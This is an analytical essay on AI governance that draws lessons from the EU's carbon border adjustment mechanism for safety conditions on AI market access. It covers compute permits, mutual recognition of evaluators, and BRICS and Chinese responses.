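The main precedents for safety conditions on AI market access are in aviation, shipping and finance. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the safety standards of ICAO, the UN aviation body, and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Governments accept these checks but fought the EU's airline carbon charge in 2012. One likely reason is that they had agreed on the safety standards through ICAO before anyone enforced them through market access, while the EU charged for carbon first and got a global scheme afterwards.

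*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) instead proposes a system modelled on emissions trading. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits for it. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so those with better safeguards would need fewer permits. If a permit for 10²⁴ operations cost €1 million, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost €10 million at a multiplier of 1. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay €5 million, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would pay €20 million.

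Neither proposal draws on CBAM. The certification scheme resembles a climate club, in which members share a climate rule and put trade penalties on outsiders, but its precedents come from elsewhere. The lessons below are therefore inferences from the carbon record, and no direct evidence from AI confirms them.

### Measuring a model's risk

CBAM depends on a unit that everyone accepts. China disputes the EU's default values for its steel, but both sides measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The shared unit lets the EU reward partial progress. At a certificate price of €75, a steelworks that cuts its emissions from 2.2 to 2.1 tonnes per tonne of steel saves its customer €7.50 on each tonne bought.

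The risk from AI models has no agreed unit of measurement. An evaluator may find that a model helps hackers more than its predecessor did, but no formula converts that finding into a charge or determines how much of the added risk the developer offsets by improving its security.

Computing power is the nearest substitute, and Christoph notes that cloud companies already meter it. But he concedes that "compute is not harm", and that developers might split up their training runs to stay below a threshold. The bill in his scheme depends on the multiplier as much as on computing power, so setting it still requires judging risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding the models to regulate, so someone must still decide what those models have to do to be safe enough.

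The contrast with carbon can be overstated. Næss-Schmidt (2026), in *Next Steps for the EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, notes that measuring embedded emissions and foreign carbon prices is also complex and requires detailed data, aligned methods and verification. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a steel beam how much carbon was emitted to make it, or by looking at an AI model how it was trained. In both cases the importing country relies on foreign records and has to find a way to trust them.

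Tracing AI through supply chains would be harder still. The EU began with basic materials and is only now extending CBAM to 417 products made from them. A ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI could in principle cover a car if an engineer used an uncertified model to design its door handles. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A workable rule would probably have to start with the models and a short list of products that run them.

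### Exclusion instead of a price

Even the most carbon-intensive steel can enter the EU if the importer pays the charge, and importers can use default emissions values when a producer has no verified data. A strict safety condition on AI would offer neither option, so a developer that failed or skipped the evaluation would lose all access to the market.

Administrative delay would therefore do much more harm. The late registration of CBAM verifiers in 2026 left importers unsure of their bills. If a safety condition had required an accredited evaluator from the first day, the same delay would have kept every foreign model out of the market for eight months.

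Losing a supplier would also hurt European customers more in AI than in steel, because they can usually buy steel elsewhere but only a few companies make the most capable models. A government might therefore hesitate to exclude one of these companies, and the company would know that. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by allowing milder steps, such as requiring extra safeguards, before a model is withdrawn from the market.

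Developers can also choose to leave a market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies may quit the UK if it imposes requirements they don't already meet. According to the study, the EU is more likely to produce a "Brussels Effect", in which companies adopt EU rules well beyond Europe, because its market is larger.

A safety condition would also be easier to boycott than CBAM. CBAM charges the importer, but the AI Act places the main duties on the developer, as the EU's emissions trading system did on airlines in 2012. Few companies develop the most capable models, and a government could forbid its own developers to show their models to a foreign evaluator, citing trade secrets or national security. The EU would then have to exclude the models or give way.

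The United States and China, which jointly opposed the EU in 2012, are the two governments best placed to do this. *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises the possibility that the Trump administration would treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

### Recognising a foreign evaluator

CBAM gives credit for a carbon price paid abroad. The nearest counterpart for AI would be for the EU to accept a safety evaluation done in the developer's own country. A hypothetical country with five AI developers, each with one model, shows how much this would change a government's choices. Only one of the developers sells in the EU, where it earns €30 million a year before the cost of evaluation. An evaluation costs €2 million wherever it takes place, and the government is considering a law that would require one for every model.

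| EU rule | Cost to the country's developers without a home law | Cost with a home law |
|---|---|---|
| The EU accepts only its own evaluators | €2 million | €12 million |
| The EU also accepts the home evaluator | €2 million | €10 million |
| The EU admits models only from certified countries | €30 million in lost earnings | €10 million |

If the EU didn't recognize evaluations done under the home country's law, that law would make an exporter pay for two evaluations of the same model. The exporter would have good reason to lobby against the law, even if it had no objection to the tests. The government's easiest choice would be to let the EU regulate the exporter and to regulate no one itself.

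Recognition removes the duplicate test and cuts the cost of the home law by 20%, from €10 million to €8 million, because one model in five is sold in the EU. This is a better deal than CBAM offers a steelworks that sells 5% of its output there, since a developer pays for an evaluation once, however many customers the model has. But the other four developers would still pay €8 million between them and gain no market access.

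A government could also set up an evaluator for exporters without passing a law. The fees and the developer's secrets would stay in the country, and the EU would get its evaluation, but models sold only at home would go untested. The EU closed a similar gap in CBAM by deducting only carbon prices that also apply to goods sold at home. It could likewise recognise a foreign evaluator only if that country's law covered all comparable models.

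Certifying whole countries gives a government by far the strongest reason to pass a safety law. Without one, its exporter loses €30 million, however safe its model is. With one, the country's developers pay €10 million and keep the market. But if the exporter earned less than €10 million in the EU, the country would be better off letting it lose the market. The pressure therefore works only on countries that have, or expect to have, substantial sales in the EU.

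It would also provoke the most resistance, because the EU would be judging another country's laws. The WTO upheld the American shrimp ban only after the United States agreed to accept other countries' programmes that were comparably effective. Trager and colleagues would let governments choose how to meet the common standards, which should make the scheme easier to defend.

None of these designs gives the home government much money. Under CBAM, a finance ministry that charges its exporters for carbon collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. An evaluation fee mostly pays for the evaluation. Christoph's permits would raise revenue, part of which he wants to spend on audit capacity in countries that lack it, but a government would first have to cap computing power. The finance ministries that had a reason to support carbon pricing would have little reason to support AI safety rules.

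### Why recognition would be hard to agree

Recognition makes sense only if the two sides' evaluations have similar consequences. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries differ over who has to evaluate a model and whether the result has any consequences. An evaluation that a developer can fail without consequence is like a carbon tax that exempts 95% of emissions. The EU would need a test similar to the one it uses to check whether a carbon price was "effectively paid", such as requiring evidence that the home regulator had delayed or restricted models that failed.

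The same study finds that some countries ban certain uses of AI outright while others allow them under conditions, so a treaty written for one approach would not fit easily into the laws of countries that take the other. But countries can add certification to existing rules. Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own regulators, did so in 2026 for prohibitions dating from 2023.

Some national accreditation bodies already accept one another's work under international arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national capacity, counts whether a country's accreditation body has joined one of these arrangements. Membership is a useful start but weak evidence that a country's laboratories can test an advanced AI model.

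Using private evaluators might make some of these negotiations unnecessary. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators, which could work in several countries if each government licensed them. A firm licensed by both India and the EU could test a model once for both. India and the EU would still have to agree on what the firm should test, or it would run two sets of tests and charge for both.

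### One version for Europe and another elsewhere

Just as steelmakers can send only their cleaner steel to Europe, a developer could offer a restricted version of its model in the EU and a less restricted one in other markets. Suppose maintaining a second version cost €1 million a year. The developer would offer both versions if applying the EU safeguards elsewhere would lose it €3 million of sales, but would sell the European version everywhere if the loss were only €500,000.

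Whether this defeats the purpose of the rule depends on the harm. A separate European version can protect a European job applicant from a biased model, but it does much less to protect a European hospital from a cyberattack, because the attacker can use the other version from abroad. Trager and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous biological and chemical agents, which someone could release far from where a model helped design them.

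Rules about a company are harder to get around than rules about its product. A developer can switch off a feature for European users, but it can't protect a model from theft only in Europe if the same model is also stored on its servers in another country. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule, so offering a separate version in Europe would avoid only some of them.

Certifying whole countries would close the gap more completely, much as charging every steelworks for its country's average emissions would stop companies from shuffling exports. But a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose market access along with careless ones, just as a charcoal-based steelworks in Brazil would pay for the emissions of its coal-based competitors.

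No access condition can do much about openly released models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help.

### What BRICS has said about AI

BRICS leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in July 2025. Parts of it resemble their objections to CBAM. The leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and said technical standards must not keep developing economies and smaller companies out of markets. They also asked for wider access to AI technology and its critical components, which most members must import.

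But the statement does not condemn the AI Act, or any other law, by name. It supports every country's right to set its own rules within its jurisdiction, a principle the EU could cite in its defence. It accepts the need for safety, independent audits against bias and a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most work. It also favours interoperable standards, which would make it easier for one country to accept another's evaluations.

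At their September 2026 summit in New Delhi, BRICS leaders promised to implement the 2025 statement and called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). The AI passages quoted in The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) are mostly about growth, access and trustworthy technology.

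The same declaration opposed CBAM by name. The group's environment ministers had opposed it in almost the same words on 18 August, as quoted in Outlook Business' *BRICS unanimously opposed the EU’s CBAM and similar carbon-linked trade barriers* (2026). The leaders also raised serious concerns about unilateral tariffs and other trade barriers, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). They could easily apply that language to a safety condition on AI if one began to hurt their companies.

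Safety conditions on AI market access have so far mostly not drawn the kind of protest that the carbon border charge did. Ministers from the BASIC countries (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) protested against a carbon border charge before the EU had proposed one, because they could already see which exporters would pay. Apart from China, these countries buy far more advanced AI than they sell. An EU safety rule may even benefit them if a developer uses the safer version everywhere. They are more likely to object to restrictions on what they can buy, such as limits on chip exports, than to tests for models entering Europe.

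### China's new AI organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brazil and Russia were among them, according to the Reuters report *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* in The Straits Times. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) reports that South Africa also signed, but no major Western democracy did. India is not on the list of founders published by the entertainment site Supercar Blondie.

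Three of the four BASIC countries therefore belong to the new body. India hosted its own AI summit in February, where representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The four are no more united on AI than on Brazil's carbon market coalition, which China joined but India and South Africa initially did not.

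The organisation's founding agreement states broad aims, including promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Neither report mentions a commitment by members to accept one another's evaluations, buy one another's models or reject Western ones. By the standard applied to CBAM's opponents, this is not yet a counter-coalition, because members have not agreed to give anything up.

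It could become the basis for one more easily than the BRICS statements on carbon could, because it will have a headquarters and a powerful sponsor that builds its own advanced models. If members accepted evaluations done under a common method, a developer approved in Shanghai could sell in many countries without meeting the EU's requirements. The Rio Times warns that companies could face separate standards, with one bloc not accepting audits from the other.

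The new body is also in some tension with the position BRICS leaders took in 2025, when they wanted AI governance to go through the UN and said that duplication must be avoided "at all costs". China Economic Review, citing Caixin, describes the organisation as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. China can reply that the agreement upholds the UN Charter and that the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the body a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023.

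Brazil has aligned itself partly with China and partly with the EU on AI, much as it did on carbon. It helped found the Chinese-led body while advancing an AI bill that closely follows the EU's risk-based approach, according to The Rio Times. This is a sensible approach for an exporter that may want to sell to both blocs.

### Spreading safety rules or hardening blocs

Trager and colleagues expect market access to be a strong incentive. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. If most large markets required certification, any country that wanted to sell AI would need it. They also argue that developing countries could join cheaply if the new organisation monitored companies on their behalf. This would address a weakness in CBAM, to which governments in poorer countries have barely responded, perhaps because they lack the officials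 to run a carbon market.

Governments also agree on safety more than the diplomatic split implies. In Shanghai, Xi called for greater awareness of AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A government that already wants safety tests could use the EU's requirement to speed them up, as India seems to have used the carbon charge to speed up its carbon market.

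The argument against this view is that governments treat advanced AI as a source of national power. Xi also spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'. InfoCom places his remarks in the context of American controls on technology exports to China, which began with Huawei in 2019 and extended to advanced chips in 2022. A certification scheme that withheld chips from outsiders would also rely on export controls, so China would have reason to see it as part of the same policy.

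Trager and colleagues acknowledge that certification would probably be necessary for buying restricted chips but not sufficient, because exporting governments also consider other things. A country could therefore adopt every safety standard and still be refused. CBAM's offer is more credible because the importer of a tonne of steel gets the deduction regardless of the exporting country's foreign policy.

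Exclusion can also strengthen the alternatives. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in its annual report that it had effectively been shut out of China's data-centre market, and that this had helped its competitors gain more customers and developers. The EU's carbon charge has had no comparable effect on steel, partly because foreign steelworks can still sell to Europe. If a safety rule cut off China's developers completely, they would have less to lose from building a separate market and less reason to care what European evaluators thought of their models.

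Trager and colleagues try to limit this danger by leaving out military AI and having national regulators rather than foreign inspectors deal with developers. This separation would help with a medical chatbot, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model that can find weaknesses in computer systems, because evaluating the model would reveal something about what the country's intelligence services could do with it.

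The pessimists seem to have the stronger case for the United States and China, which have the most advanced models to protect and the means to retaliate. Recognition of local evaluators could still make safety rules more attractive to Brazil, India and South Africa, provided the EU accepts the results in practice. Starting with a small group of willing countries, the fallback Trager and colleagues suggest, would be easier than getting Washington and Beijing to agree, but it would at first leave out the two most important suppliers. China also already has its own organisation, which it can invite other countries to join.
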